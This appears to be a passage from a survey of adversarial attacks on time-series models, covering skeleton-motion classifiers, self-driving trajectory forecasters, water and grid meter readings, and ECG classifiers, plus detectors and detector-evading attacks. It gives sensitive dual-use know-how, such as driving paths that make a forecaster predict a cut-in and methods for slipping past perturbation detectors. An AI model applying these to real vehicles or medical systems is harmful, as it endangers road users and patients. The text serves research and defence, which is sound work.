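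A constraint can also help an attack meet a goal that it does not directly optimise. Ding and colleagues counted how many examples escaped a detector, and Tamura and colleagues tested examples on a network that was not used to build them. The most damaging perturbation for one network may not be the most damaging for another, so an attack restricted to a smaller set of perturbations can transfer better. The subset argument only covers attacks that optimise the quantity researchers later measure.

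Researchers can remove the effect of the search by giving the box attack the constrained attack's successful examples as extra starting points, provided that they all lie inside the box. The box attack's success rate is then guaranteed to be at least as high as the constrained attack's, and the difference between the two is an estimate of how much the constraint lowers the success rate.

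## Attacks on movement and sensor data held to physical limits

When a series records the movement of a body or a vehicle, physics supplies part of the allowed set, so the attacker has less to estimate from samples. Suppose a sensor records a car's position along a road ten times a second, and an attacker shifts the positions alternately by +0.1 and −0.1 metres. Three neighbouring positions imply an acceleration of

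$$a_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The shifts change the numerator by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 metres. With Δt = 0.1 seconds, the added acceleration is 0.4/0.01 = 40 m/s², about four times gravity. A car braking hard on a dry road reaches about 10 m/s². A budget box of 10 cm therefore permits motion no car can make, although 10 cm is a small fraction of a lane's width.

The sampling rate matters as much as the size of the shift. The same shifts add 10 m/s² of acceleration at five positions a second, but only 1.6 m/s², the level of ordinary braking, at two positions a second.

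### Bones and joints

A skeleton recording gives the positions or angles of a person's joints in each frame, usually with fewer than 100 degrees of freedom. A perturbation budget on joint positions counts a change that stretches a bone the same as one that rotates it, if both move the joint equally far. For example, moving the wrist 3 cm directly away from the elbow stretches a 30 cm forearm by 10%. Swinging the forearm about the elbow by just under 6 degrees also moves the wrist 3 cm, but keeps the bone the same length.

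*BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) attacks classifiers that name the action in a movement recording, such as eating or running. The attack uses only the label that the classifier returns. It starts with a different recording, whose label is already wrong for the original recording x, and moves it towards x while keeping the label wrong.

Each round starts with random exploration, a small random step at right angles to the line between the current motion x′ and x. This looks for a better route without changing the distance to x much. The step moves the spine less than other joints, because changes there are conspicuous and do little to fool the classifier. Next comes aimed probing, a step straight towards the original:

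$$\tilde{x} = x' + \beta\,(x - x').$$

If this restores the correct label, the attack tries a smaller β. The last step, manifold projection, looks for the motion z that minimises

$$L(\tilde{x}, z) + w\,L(\ddot{x}, \ddot{z}),$$

where L is the Euclidean distance and two dots mark acceleration. The bones in z must keep their original lengths, every joint angle must stay within anatomical limits, and the label must stay wrong. Matching the original accelerations is only a preference with weight w. Diao and colleagues convert positions to joint angles, which keeps the bone lengths fixed whatever the angles do, and then use a numerical optimiser to enforce the angle limits.

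Sometimes the classifier labels the projected motion correctly again. The attack then moves only part of the way from the last misclassified motion towards the projected one. A point between the two can have bones of the wrong length, so the final result is not always on the manifold.

The main tests of BASAR used three classifiers (ST-GCN, MS-G3D and SGN) and three datasets. HDM05 has 2,337 clean recordings of 130 actions, NTU 60 has about 56,600 noisier ones of 60 actions, and Kinetics-400 has over 260,000 skeletons extracted from YouTube videos. BASAR succeeded every time, but this is little evidence about the classifiers, since the search starts from a wrong label and never accepts a correct one. Boundary Attack, an image attack of the same kind, also had a 100% success rate, but on NTU 60 it changed the bone lengths of motions aimed at MS-G3D by 912% on average, compared with 8% for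 BASAR.

A more informative measure is the percentage of successful motions in which every frame satisfies the bone-length and joint-limit constraints. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added two newer classifiers, the last two in this table.

| Classifier | HDM05, any wrong label | HDM05, chosen label | NTU 60, any wrong label | NTU 60, chosen label |
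|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55 | 56.98 | 4.68 | 0.63 |
| MS-G3D | 0.13 | 1.64 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| SGN | 60.52 | 20.96 | 28.95 | 2.63 |
| CTR-GCN | 45.0 | – | 2.2 | – |
| FR-HEAD | 93.2 | – | 10.8 | – |

Both papers conclude that on-manifold adversarial samples are "rather common" in skeletal motion. That holds for four of the five classifiers on HDM05, but attacks on MS-G3D almost never produced one, and on NTU 60 the rate exceeded 11% only for SGN. Kinetics-400 has too many missing joints for this measure. Without the projection step, the rate on HDM05 was zero for ST-GCN, MS-G3D and SGN, so the step works where such samples exist. Projection can also move the sample further from the original motion. For SGN on HDM05, it raised the average change in joint position from 7.93 to 11.53.

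The projection step also works with other attacks. When Diao and colleagues added it to Rays, another image attack that uses only predicted labels, the success rate against SGN on HDM05 within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 rose from 73.1% to 96.0%. An ideal attack cannot do better with fewer allowed perturbations, so the projection must have improved the search.

Fifty people judged the results on HDM05, where the recordings are clean enough for a disturbance to show. In one test, they compared a projected motion with one made without projection, and chose the projected motion as more natural about 85% of the time. In a stricter test, they saw the original beside a second motion and were asked whether the two looked the same. Some of the second motions were unaltered copies, and the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 80% of these. The participants saw no difference in 89.9% of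 the attacked motions, with rates of 94.6% for on-manifold motions and 84.7% for the rest.

The strict test covered only ST-GCN and MS-G3D. Fooling SGN takes larger changes, and Diao and colleagues expect many of the on-manifold motions made to fool it to look natural on their own but fail a side-by-side comparison. They suspect SGN is harder to fool because it also encodes which joint is which.

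### A gradient attack with penalties

BASAR needs no gradients, but it needs many queries. Its attacks on ST-GCN averaged 3,636 queries on HDM05 and 7,337 on NTU 60. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses full access to the model and 50 steps of PGD to attack forecasters that predict where each joint will be over the next second or so.

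They do not project onto the set of possible poses. The attack maximises

$$L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda\,(L_{\text{temp}} + L_{\text{BL}}),$$

where the first term is the prediction error, the second penalises changes to each joint's velocity and acceleration, and the third penalises changes in bone length. After each step, the attack clips every coordinate to a budget box whose width depends on the size of the skeleton. For Human3.6M, a standard motion-capture dataset, the smallest box allows about 3 mm in each direction.

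The table shows the average error in joint position one second ahead, in millimetres, for three forecasters under that box.

| Attack | LTD | TrajectoryCNN | HRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.3 | 110.6 | 112.1 |
| Box only | 267.7 | 284.6 | 248.7 |
| Box and velocity/acceleration penalty | 224.4 | 249.6 | 217.6 |
| Box and bone-length penalty | 232.5 | 259.9 | 220.6 |
| Box and both penalties | 210.5 | 233.8 | 209.4 |

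With both penalties, the attack added 63% to 71% as much error as the box attack. For LTD, the average change in bone length fell from 2.67 to 1.00 mm, and the average change in joint acceleration fell by 88%. Most, but not all, of the added error therefore did not depend on gross violations of physics.

Penalties leave small violations in place. Duan and colleagues found the altered poses hard to spot individually, but when they animated the sequence, the person seemed to shake. As printed, the bone-length term adds up all the bone lengths before comparing the totals, so a longer arm can offset a shorter leg.

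Changes to the last frames of the recording increased forecast error the most. HRI's error one second ahead rose from 112.1 to 191.6 mm when the attack changed only the last two of its 50 input frames, but only to 112.9 mm when it changed 16 frames at the start. Position and speed at the end of a recording strongly affect any forecast. They are also easy to falsify, because a penalty computed only on the recorded frames does not account for whether the person could move from the altered last pose into the movement that actually followed.

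### Limits taken from traffic data

A self-driving car forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the attacker drives one of those vehicles along a path chosen to make the forecast wrong. Because a real car has to follow the path, physical limits restrict what the attacker can do, and staying within them also helps the attacker avoid notice.

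The attack limits speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes, known as jerk. For each quantity, the researchers took the mean over the dataset plus or minus three standard deviations. They also kept every position within 1 metre of the original, so that a car in the middle of its lane would stay in it. These are some of the resulting maximums:

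| Dataset | Positions per second | Speed (m/s) | Forward acceleration (m/s²) | Forward jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 2 | 21.1 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| NGSIM | 5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| nuScenes | 2 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The acceleration limit for Apolloscape is nearly seven times that for NGSIM, although the cars are presumably similar. Such limits reflect the roads, the drivers and the noise in the recordings, as well as what a car can do. At two positions per second, the alternating shift of 0.1 metres adds 1.6 m/s² of acceleration and 6.4 m/s³ of jerk. For a car at steady speed, this is within Apolloscape's forward limits but exceeds nuScenes's jerk limit.

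The attack enforces the limits by scaling down the whole perturbation Δ. It finds the largest θ between 0 and 1 for which H + θΔ satisfies all the limits, where H is the original path. This is fast, requires only checking the limits, and preserves the shape of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues base their method on PGD, but this step is not a projection in the usual sense, because H + θΔ is generally not the allowed path closest to H + Δ.

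Suppose the limits allow up to 2 m/s² of extra acceleration at each of ten moments. The gradient step adds 1 m/s² at nine of them and 4 m/s² at the tenth.

| Method | Nine moments, first step | Tenth moment, first step | Nine moments, second step | Tenth moment, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale everything by θ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Clip each acceleration | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Scaling multiplies every change in a perturbation by the same factor, θ, so one change that is too large shrinks all the others. Suppose a gradient step changes nine accelerations by 1 and a tenth by 4, and each change is limited to 2. Scaling sets θ to one half, which leaves changes of 0.5 and 2. If the next step is the same, the totals become 1.5 and 6, θ becomes one third, and the changes return to 0.5 and 2. Clipping limits each change separately, so the other nine can grow to 2. It also gives the closest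 allowed point when distance is measured in acceleration. If the loss is linear, with slopes of 1 for the nine changes and 4 for the tenth, scaling raises it by 12.5 and clipping by 26. Scaling does worst when the original path already sits at a limit. If a driver is braking as hard as the limit allows at one moment, any perturbation that adds braking there gives θ = 0, which removes all the other changes too. A scaled attack can therefore miss errors that other perturbations within the same limits would reveal.

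The attack still raised the average distance between predicted and true positions by 167% across ten combinations of model and dataset. For the forecaster GRIP++ on Apolloscape, that distance rose from 1.97 to 7.14 metres. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width in the direction the attacker wanted. When the position limit was tightened from 1 metre to 0.2 metres on Apolloscape, the attack still raised the average error by 86%.

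In one simulated scene, another car drove straight ahead beside the self-driving car. The attack altered the other car's positions by at most half a metre, and the forecast showed it cutting in. The planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than the software permits in normal driving.

### Steering through a vehicle model

Another approach is to perturb what the driver does and work out the positions from that. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) describe the driver's inputs as an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius. At each time step, a vehicle model updates the speed v and the heading ψ:

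$$v_{\text{new}} = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + \kappa\,v\,\Delta t.$$

The car then moves a distance of v_new × Δt in the direction of its new heading.

The attack runs the model backwards to recover the accelerations and curvatures from a recorded path, perturbs them by gradient steps, and runs the model forwards to get the new path. It may change each acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and both must also stay within overall limits. Each value has its own limits, so the projection is again plain clipping. This box around accelerations and curvatures excludes many paths that a box around positions would allow. At ten steps a second, for example, a change of at most 2 m/s² allows an alternating shift in position of only 5 mm.

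However, small inputs add up. An extra 2 m/s² for one second puts the car 1.1 metres further along. Schumann and colleagues therefore add a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance in metres from the original trajectory. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches 0.9, and the attack halves any step that would take d past 0.9. One version measures d from the car's original position at the same moment. Another measures it from the nearest point on the original path, which limits sideways drift but lets the car run early or late.

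A forecasting attack alters the past positions given to the model, then scores the forecast against the car's original future path. But a car with the altered past may be unable to follow that path. For example, if the car originally turned left, the perturbation may leave it too fast or badly angled to make the turn. A forecast that it will go straight then counts as an error, even though it is correct. To avoid this, Schumann and colleagues perturb the future inputs together with the past ones, and keep the future path near the original.

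The attacks were tested on Trajectron++, a widely used trajectory forecaster, with 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator. The model received 1.2 seconds of driving data and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. Every attack had to keep each past position within 0.9 metres of the car's actual position at that moment.

| Attack | Average prediction error (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.115 |
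| On positions, with no limits on dynamics | 4.045 |
| On positions, with data-based limits and θ scaling | 3.073 |
| On driver inputs, through the vehicle model | 1.030 |
| On driver inputs, with the future path limited too | 0.250 |

Requiring a vehicle model to produce the path removed about three quarters of the error that the first attack added. When the future path was limited too, the attack roughly doubled the unattacked model's error, whereas the attack on positions had multiplied it by 35. The attacked positions in the second row implied an average acceleration of 53 m/s² and turns with a radius of about 5 cm.

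The third row is harder to explain because its paths still had an average acceleration of 49 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² in the original driving. Sensible limits on acceleration would have ruled this out, so either the limits were very loose on this dataset or the attack did not fully enforce them. Zhang and colleagues also checked three real positions on each side of the altered stretch, so that it joined smoothly onto what came next, whereas Schumann and colleagues describe their version as limiting only the past. The row may therefore understate how effective data-based limits can be.

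The search may also have contributed to the drop to 1.030. All the attacks used an initial step size of 0.01, which affects a position in metres differently from an acceleration, and the attack on positions did not start from the other attack's results.

### Checking the physics afterwards

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies physical limits when judging success, not during the search. The attack's only feedback is whether the forecast error exceeds a chosen threshold. It starts from a random path that pushes the error above this threshold and moves towards the original path, alternating sideways and forward steps much as BASAR does, but without a projection. A path that fools the forecaster counts as a success only if it also satisfies a model of vehicle dynamics.

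Li and colleagues argue that rigid limits trap the search in poor solutions, and that a path close enough to the original will be realistic anyway. The 40 m/s² example shows that closeness alone does not ensure a realistic path at ten positions a second. The argument is more plausible for their datasets, which have two positions a second. Even at that rate, shifts of 0.45 metres in alternating directions, about the largest average perturbation they report, would add 7.2 m/s² of acceleration.

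Between 41% and 81% of attacks made a car seem to be turning, speeding up or slowing down when it was not. The lowest rate was for a version of Trajectron++ that also takes a map as input, which the attacker cannot alter by driving. The published rates combine two conditions, fooling the forecaster and passing the dynamics check, so they cannot be used to work out how many paths met only the first.

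In a separate test of accuracy, average errors grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. Those factors depend heavily on the error thresholds, because the search keeps shrinking the perturbation until the error is only just above the threshold. For Trajectron++ without a map, the error ended at 4.23 metres on Apolloscape, where the threshold was 3.5, and at 8.15 on nuScenes, where it was 7.5.

### Meters that have to agree

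Physical laws also relate the readings of sensors that don't measure movement. If a water pipe splits in two, the flow in equals the total flow out, so the reading on the incoming pipe, m₁, must equal the sum of the readings on the two branches, m₂ + m₃. *ConAML* (2020) studies attacks on machine-learning models that use such readings, where the altered readings must satisfy linear equations or inequalities.

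Suppose the meters on a main pipe and its two branches read 10, 6 and 4 litres a second, and the budget is 0.3 for each meter. If the gradient has signs (+, +, −), a box attack changes the readings to 10.3, 6.3 and 3.7. The branches now add up to 10.0, which is 0.3 less than the main pipe's reading, and an operator can find this mismatch with simple arithmetic.

To respect the equation, the perturbation δ must satisfy δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃ = 0. With c = (1, −1, −1), the closest perturbation that does so is

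$$\delta - \frac{c\cdot\delta}{c\cdot c}\,c = (0.3,\, 0.3,\, -0.3) - \frac{0.3}{3}\,(1,\, -1,\, -1) = (0.2,\, 0.4,\, -0.2).$$

The second change is over budget. Multiplying its three values by 0.75 gives (0.15, 0.30, −0.15), which fits the budget. The meters now read 10.15, 6.30 and 3.85, which still satisfy the equation because 6.30 + 3.85 = 10.15. In this case, the scaled change is also the closest point that meets both constraints.

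The equation leaves two independent ways to vary three readings. An attacker who controls only the two branch meters can only raise one reading and lower the other by the same amount. An attacker who controls a single meter cannot change its reading without violating the equation. This restriction matters in a plant or a power grid, where the meters are spread out and few attackers could reach them all.

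Inequalities restrict an attack much less than equations do. If an unmetered branch also draws water from the junction, the rule becomes m₁ ≥ m₂ + m₃, and the box attack's readings of 10.3, 6.3 and 3.7 satisfy it. Real meters are also inexact, so even an equation needs some tolerance, which the attacker can use up.

*ConAML* searches for adversarial readings step by step under linear constraints of this kind. In simulations of a power grid and a water-treatment system, its attacks still substantially reduced the models' performance. The flow equation covers only one moment at a time, so readings that jump up and down every second can satisfy it. A realistic attack on meters would also need limits on how fast a flow can change.

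### Possible motion that nobody would make

Physical limits can show that a signal is possible, to the extent that the model of the car, body or pipe is accurate, but not that anyone would behave that way. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial paths kept changing acceleration, which a real car can do but few drivers would. Each change stays within three standard deviations, but the limits do not restrict the number of changes.

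A simple detector that measures how much the acceleration varies caught 88% of the adversarial paths. It also flagged 27% of normal paths, because acceleration varies as much in some ordinary driving. If one car in a thousand were attacking, the detector would raise about 307 false alarms for each attacker it caught.

Physical limits also do not guarantee that the correct output stays the same. Diao and colleagues showed people attacked motions, each with its original label and the label the classifier had given it, and asked which fitted better. People chose the original label for 88% of the motions made to fool ST-GCN, but for only 67% of those made to fool SGN. The classifier may therefore have been right about the altered motion in up to a third of the SGN trials. The trials used only attacked motions, so some of the disagreement may come from actions that are hard to recognise from a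 skeleton even without an attack.

With vehicles, the attacker determines the correct answer by where they drive next, so the attack has to include the future path. The correct answer is less clear with meters. Accurate meters would show 10.15, 6.30 and 3.85 if those were the real flows. If a model raises an alarm at these readings, it is mistaken only if those flows would have been safe, which the equation doesn't determine.

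## Tests of realism with human judges and trained detectors

Most time series have no equations of motion to check them against, and a small norm does not show that a perturbed series looks real. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel of a photograph and one time step of a heartbeat by the same 37.72%. The change is hard to notice in the photograph but makes an obvious spike in the heartbeat.

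Researchers have also measured realism by asking people to judge the perturbed series, training a detector to find them, calculating how far they lie from the rest of their class, or computing statistics of smoothness and regularity.

### What judges were asked

Two attacks with the same budget can look very different to an expert. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that classifies heart rhythm in recordings of 9 to 60 seconds. They used ordinary PGD and a smoothed version that averages neighbouring changes. For each attack, two clinicians saw 100 pairs of traces and tried to pick the perturbed trace in each. They were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Both attacks clip changes at the same ε in the paper's settings, and averaging cannot increase the largest change,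 so an ℓ∞ limit would not have predicted this difference.

The paper calls the smoothed traces indistinguishable from the originals, which is a little too strong. One clinician, a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, told them apart correctly in 65% of the pairs, and the other did so in 59%. Random guesses on 100 pairs typically fall within about five percentage points of 50%, so the specialist could probably see some difference, while the other clinician may have been guessing. In a separate test, the clinicians gave both traces in a pair the same diagnosis for an average of 246.5 out of 250 pairs, so the smoothed attack rarely changed the true label.

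Lay judges and experts can also give different answers because researchers ask them different questions. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared ECG attacks that penalise the ℓ2 norm with attacks that penalise roughness, measured as the variance of the step-to-step differences in δ. Fifty-seven people recruited online saw an original with two perturbed versions and chose the version closer to the original. They chose the smooth version in 81% of its comparisons with the ℓ2 version. Three cardiologists instead diagnosed 48 shuffled traces and gave every perturbed trace the same diagnosis as its original, whichever penalty the attack had used.

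The two attacks therefore scored the same on the diagnosis test, while the lay judges strongly preferred one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists diagnosed from the intervals between peaks, whereas most of the changes were in the valleys. The cardiologists thought the changes could be instrument noise, yet the plotted ℓ2 example has runs of small peaks that the researchers describe as almost impossible in a heartbeat. A correct diagnosis shows that the attack preserved the trace's label, but it doesn't show that the trace looks real. The lay judges could compare shapes, but most would not know which shapes a heart can produce.

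To test realism alone, researchers could show judges each trace without its original and ask whether it is real. *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* describes such a test with 50 traces, some from patients and some from a generative model. Three cardiologists classified 52%, 44% and 44% of them correctly. The same design would work for adversarial examples, which this test did not include, preferably with more traces. With only 50, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% would still score 54% or less about a quarter of the time.

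Having many judges helps less if they are not paying attention. *SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for judging adversarial images, gives each participant 50 real images, 50 modified ones and six attention checks. It excludes anyone who fails two or more checks, and can screen out people who answer too fast or keep giving the same answer. Diao and colleagues used unaltered copies for a similar purpose in their tests of BASAR.

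Some attacks would fail any such test. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes a hardware attack that adds prominent noise to the measured signal, and acknowledges that a specialist who looked at the trace could become suspicious.

### A study of 82 judges that tested the output

*Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) attacked models that use the movements of one person's skeleton to predict how a second person should react. In one example, a slightly altered handshake made the model predict a punch in response. The attack changed only the depth coordinate of each joint.

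The 82 judges were computer science staff and students. For each of five target reactions, they saw six of the model's outputs, arranged from the smallest input budget (0.075) to the largest (0.45), and chose the first one they thought showed the target reaction. For punching, 58 judges chose the output at the smallest budget. For pushing, 49 of the 79 recorded answers were for the output at 0.375. The researchers used these answers to set how close an output must be to its target to count as a success.

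The judges therefore assessed whether the attack had worked, not whether the altered handshake looked natural. The study relied on a small ε to keep it looking natural.

To keep the input natural, the attack also penalises movement between neighbouring frames:

$$L_{\text{temporal}} = \sum_t \big(\|x'_t - x'_{t-1}\|_2 + \|x'_t - x'_{t+1}\|_2\big).$$

Koren and colleagues plotted one movement with and without this penalty. Without it, the body's position sometimes changed abruptly in a single frame, while with it, smaller changes in the same direction came before any large one. They give no measurements of this effect and did not ask the judges about it. The penalty is lowest for a person who stands still, so it discourages fast natural movements as well as jitter.

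### Distance from the class

Wang, Du and colleagues argue that the smallest perturbation is not always the best hidden one, because it may move a series towards the wrong class. Their Camouflage Coefficient compares the perturbed series x′ with its original class i and with the class j that the model assigns to it:

$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j}.$$

Here m is the mean of a class and d is the average distance of its members from that mean. A value below 1 means the series is still relatively closer to its original class.

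The TSFool attack searches for a series that the classifier already mislabels even though it resembles its true class. It then moves a similar, correctly labelled series towards the mislabelled one until the label is about to change, and adds a little random noise to change it. The table shows average results for recurrent classifiers on ten UCR datasets, with the size of the perturbation given relative to the range of the data. HopSkipJump is a successor to Boundary Attack.

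| Attack | Success rate (%) | Perturbation size (%) | Camouflage Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1 | 37.1 | 1.080 |
| PGD | 76.8 | 22.7 | 0.994 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 69.9 | 5.2 | 0.937 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.2 | 3.9 | 0.887 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.0 | 3.0 | 0.879 |
| TSFool | 87.8 | 4.6 | 0.815 |

TSFool has the best coefficient here, but it selects which series to attack. When the other methods attacked the same series, Boundary Attack had a success rate of only 39%, but its coefficient fell to 0.625, well below TSFool's. An extended version of TSFool that attacks every test series had a coefficient of 0.779, and its perturbations were more than twice as large as the original version's.

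The researchers tested the coefficient with 65 volunteers, using heartbeats from ECG200. In the first study, volunteers saw a TSFool example drawn over each of the two classes and chose the class it fitted better. More volunteers chose the original class in five of seven cases, and it received 57% of all votes. In one of the other two cases, 48 of the 65 volunteers chose the wrong class, so a low coefficient does not guarantee that people will match an example to its original class.

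In the second study, volunteers compared examples that TSFool and PGD had made from the same heartbeat, and 87% of the votes went to TSFool's as the better fit for the original class. The average coefficient was 0.63 for TSFool's examples and 0.97 for PGD's. But PGD generally made much larger changes, so the volunteers may have been reacting to the size of the changes.

The coefficient also has the weaknesses of the distance it uses. Suppose a smooth series of 100 values lies 5 from the mean of its own class and 10 from that of the other class, and both classes have the same spread. Its coefficient is 0.5. Adding a sawtooth of ±0.1, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and is nearly at right angles to any smooth difference, changes the distances to about √26 ≈ 5.10 and √101 ≈ 10.05. The coefficient rises only to 0.507, even though the sawtooth would be obvious on a plot. A series ten times as far from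 both means would also score 0.5, despite resembling neither class. In heartbeats, the mean itself may look unnatural, because averaging spikes that come at different times produces a low, broad hump.

### Detectors that measure irregularity

A detector can look for irregularities that a distance metric doesn't capture. One group of detectors uses two statistics from chaos theory, sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis. Sample entropy measures how often two stretches of a series that match for a few steps also match at the next step. Jitter breaks such matches. Detrended fluctuation analysis adds up the deviations from the mean, fits a straight line to the running total in each short window, and measures how far the total is from these lines.

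Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, trained detectors on these statistics for 55 UCR datasets. With ε = 0.1, the detectors' accuracy averaged about 86% for FGSM and 82% for BIM, against 50% for guessing. On spectrographs of coffee, meat, olive oil, strawberry purée and wine, accuracy was at least 98% for FGSM. On the heartbeats of ECG200, it was only 50% to 68%, depending on the classifier under attack. As the roughness calculations for autoregressive series suggested, a perturbation with the same ε is much easier to detect on a very smooth signal.

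Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, turn the series into an image first. A recurrence plot is a grid in which each cell shows how much the values at two time steps differ:

$$R(t, u) = |x_t - x_u|.$$

A flat line gives a blank plot, and adding a constant to the line leaves it blank. Adding a sawtooth of ±0.1 turns the plot into a checkerboard of 0 and 0.2. The detector makes two copies of the plot. Morphological opening removes small bright specks from one, and closing fills small dark gaps in the other. Opening would set the whole checkerboard to 0 and closing would set it all to 0.2, while neither would change the blank plot.

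The detector adjusts each plot for local contrast and summarises the spread of its values with two numbers, which gives six numbers per series. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the numbers from unperturbed series and flags any series that falls outside it. It needs no adversarial examples for training, so it should depend less on the artefacts of one attack.

Across all 85 datasets of the older UCR archive, this detector ranked significantly better than an earlier one based on chaos statistics, which failed to produce usable values on 13 of them. The tests covered FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum, all with ε = 0.1. Plots for two datasets suggest that the detector can distinguish adversarial perturbations from random noise of the same strength. However, the attackers did not know about the detector, and Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar leave tests with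 informed attackers to future work.

### Attacks designed to evade detection

Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors for images, and informed attackers have had similar success with time series. Kim and colleagues noticed that BIM makes the same size of change on flat stretches as on steep ones, where it is less visible. Their trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA) therefore scales the budget to the local variation:

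$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

where σ_t is the standard deviation in a window of five steps and σ_max is the largest such value in the series. If a flat stretch varies a twentieth as much as the steepest part, a budget of 0.1 shrinks to 0.005 there. Once the label is wrong, the attack adds a penalty for departing from these limits. As printed, the penalty also applies to changes smaller than the limit, although the text describes it as restraining only larger ones.

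The attack also sums the gradient over each window and changes only the windows with a large total, including more windows if it has not succeeded halfway through. Windows in which the gradient alternates in sign have small totals, so this selection should also help to avoid sawteeth.

The first three columns of numbers give the detectors' average accuracy. The last three give the average attack success rate when a series has to get past both a detector and the classifier. For this second test, the researchers trained the detector on examples from all three attacks, including TIA. All figures are percentages.

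| Classifier | FGSM detected | BIM detected | TIA detected | FGSM success | BIM success | TIA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88 | 87 | 62 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 41.2 |
| Convolutional | 87 | 81 | 64 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 52.9 |
| LSTM | 85 | 78 | 61 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 44.4 |

Choosing intervals accounts for most of the improvement. For the convolutional network, this step alone lowered BIM's detection rate from 81% to 65%, and adding the trend-adaptive loss lowered it only slightly further, to 64%. Training the detector on TIA examples did not stop the attack, which suggests that the two statistics contain too little information about it. A detector with other features might do better.

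### The concealed attack

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, put a detector inside the attack. Their discriminator D estimates the probability that a series is adversarial. Each step then raises the classifier's loss and lowers this probability together:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\big[L(f(x^t), y) - \alpha \log D(x^t)\big]\Big).$$

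A larger α puts more weight on hiding. Another version needs no α because it maximises the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is high only when both terms are high. Neither version projects the perturbation back into a budget box, so 40 steps of 0.03 could move a value by as much as 1.2, and only the discriminator limits the perturbation.

To train the discriminator, the researchers start with a mixture of original series and series attacked with large steps, which are easy to tell apart. As long as the discriminator's accuracy is above 90%, they cut the step size by 20%, generate new examples and continue training. This usually takes five to eight rounds and reduces the step size from 0.03 to between 0.005 and 0.01. The discriminator has the same type of architecture as the classifier and stays fixed during the concealed attack.

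The experiments used six UCR datasets: Coffee, FreezerRegularTrain, GunPoint, GunPointMaleVersusFemale, PowerCons and Strawberry. The four classifiers were ResCNN, PatchTST, RNNAttention (a recurrent network) and S4 (a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary of the series forward in time). Efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on the attacked series, concealability is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. The table averages results over all 24 pairs of dataset and classifier.

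| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| Concealed, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| Concealed, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The weighted sum more than tripled concealability but modestly reduced efficiency. Its overall score was higher than the smooth attack's in 18 of the 24 combinations, equal in one and lower in five. The method also improved PGD but worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that changes randomly chosen points one at a time. The researchers suspect that SimBA's changes are too random for a discriminator to learn a pattern.

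These scores show that the attack can fool a detector when it has access to the detector's gradients, which is much the same task as fooling the classifier. They are weaker evidence of realism, because the discriminator that guides the attack is also used to evaluate it. Sokerin and colleagues trained every discriminator only on the plain attacks, so it is unclear whether a new discriminator trained on concealed examples would detect them. They also chose each attack's settings and stopping point using the overall score that they report. Their plots show fewer visible artefacts, but no human judges assessed the series.

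The discriminators sometimes failed to detect even the plain attack. On Coffee with ResCNN, plain iterative FGSM had a perfect overall score of 1.0, so the discriminator caught none of its examples. The discriminator had trained on the same kind of attack, but with fewer and mostly smaller steps. A detector that has learned an attack's artefacts at one strength can therefore miss the attack at another.

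### Tests that rank attacks differently

Wang, Du and colleagues also ran four standard anomaly detectors, which do not train on adversarial examples. The table compares the detectors' F1 scores with the Camouflage Coefficient. Lower values of both are better for the attacker.

| Test | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's | HopSkipJump | TSFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage Coefficient | 0.994 | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.815 |
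| One-class support vector machine | 0.245 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.062 |
| Isolation forest | 0.269 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.378 | 0.053 | 0.115 | 0.064 |
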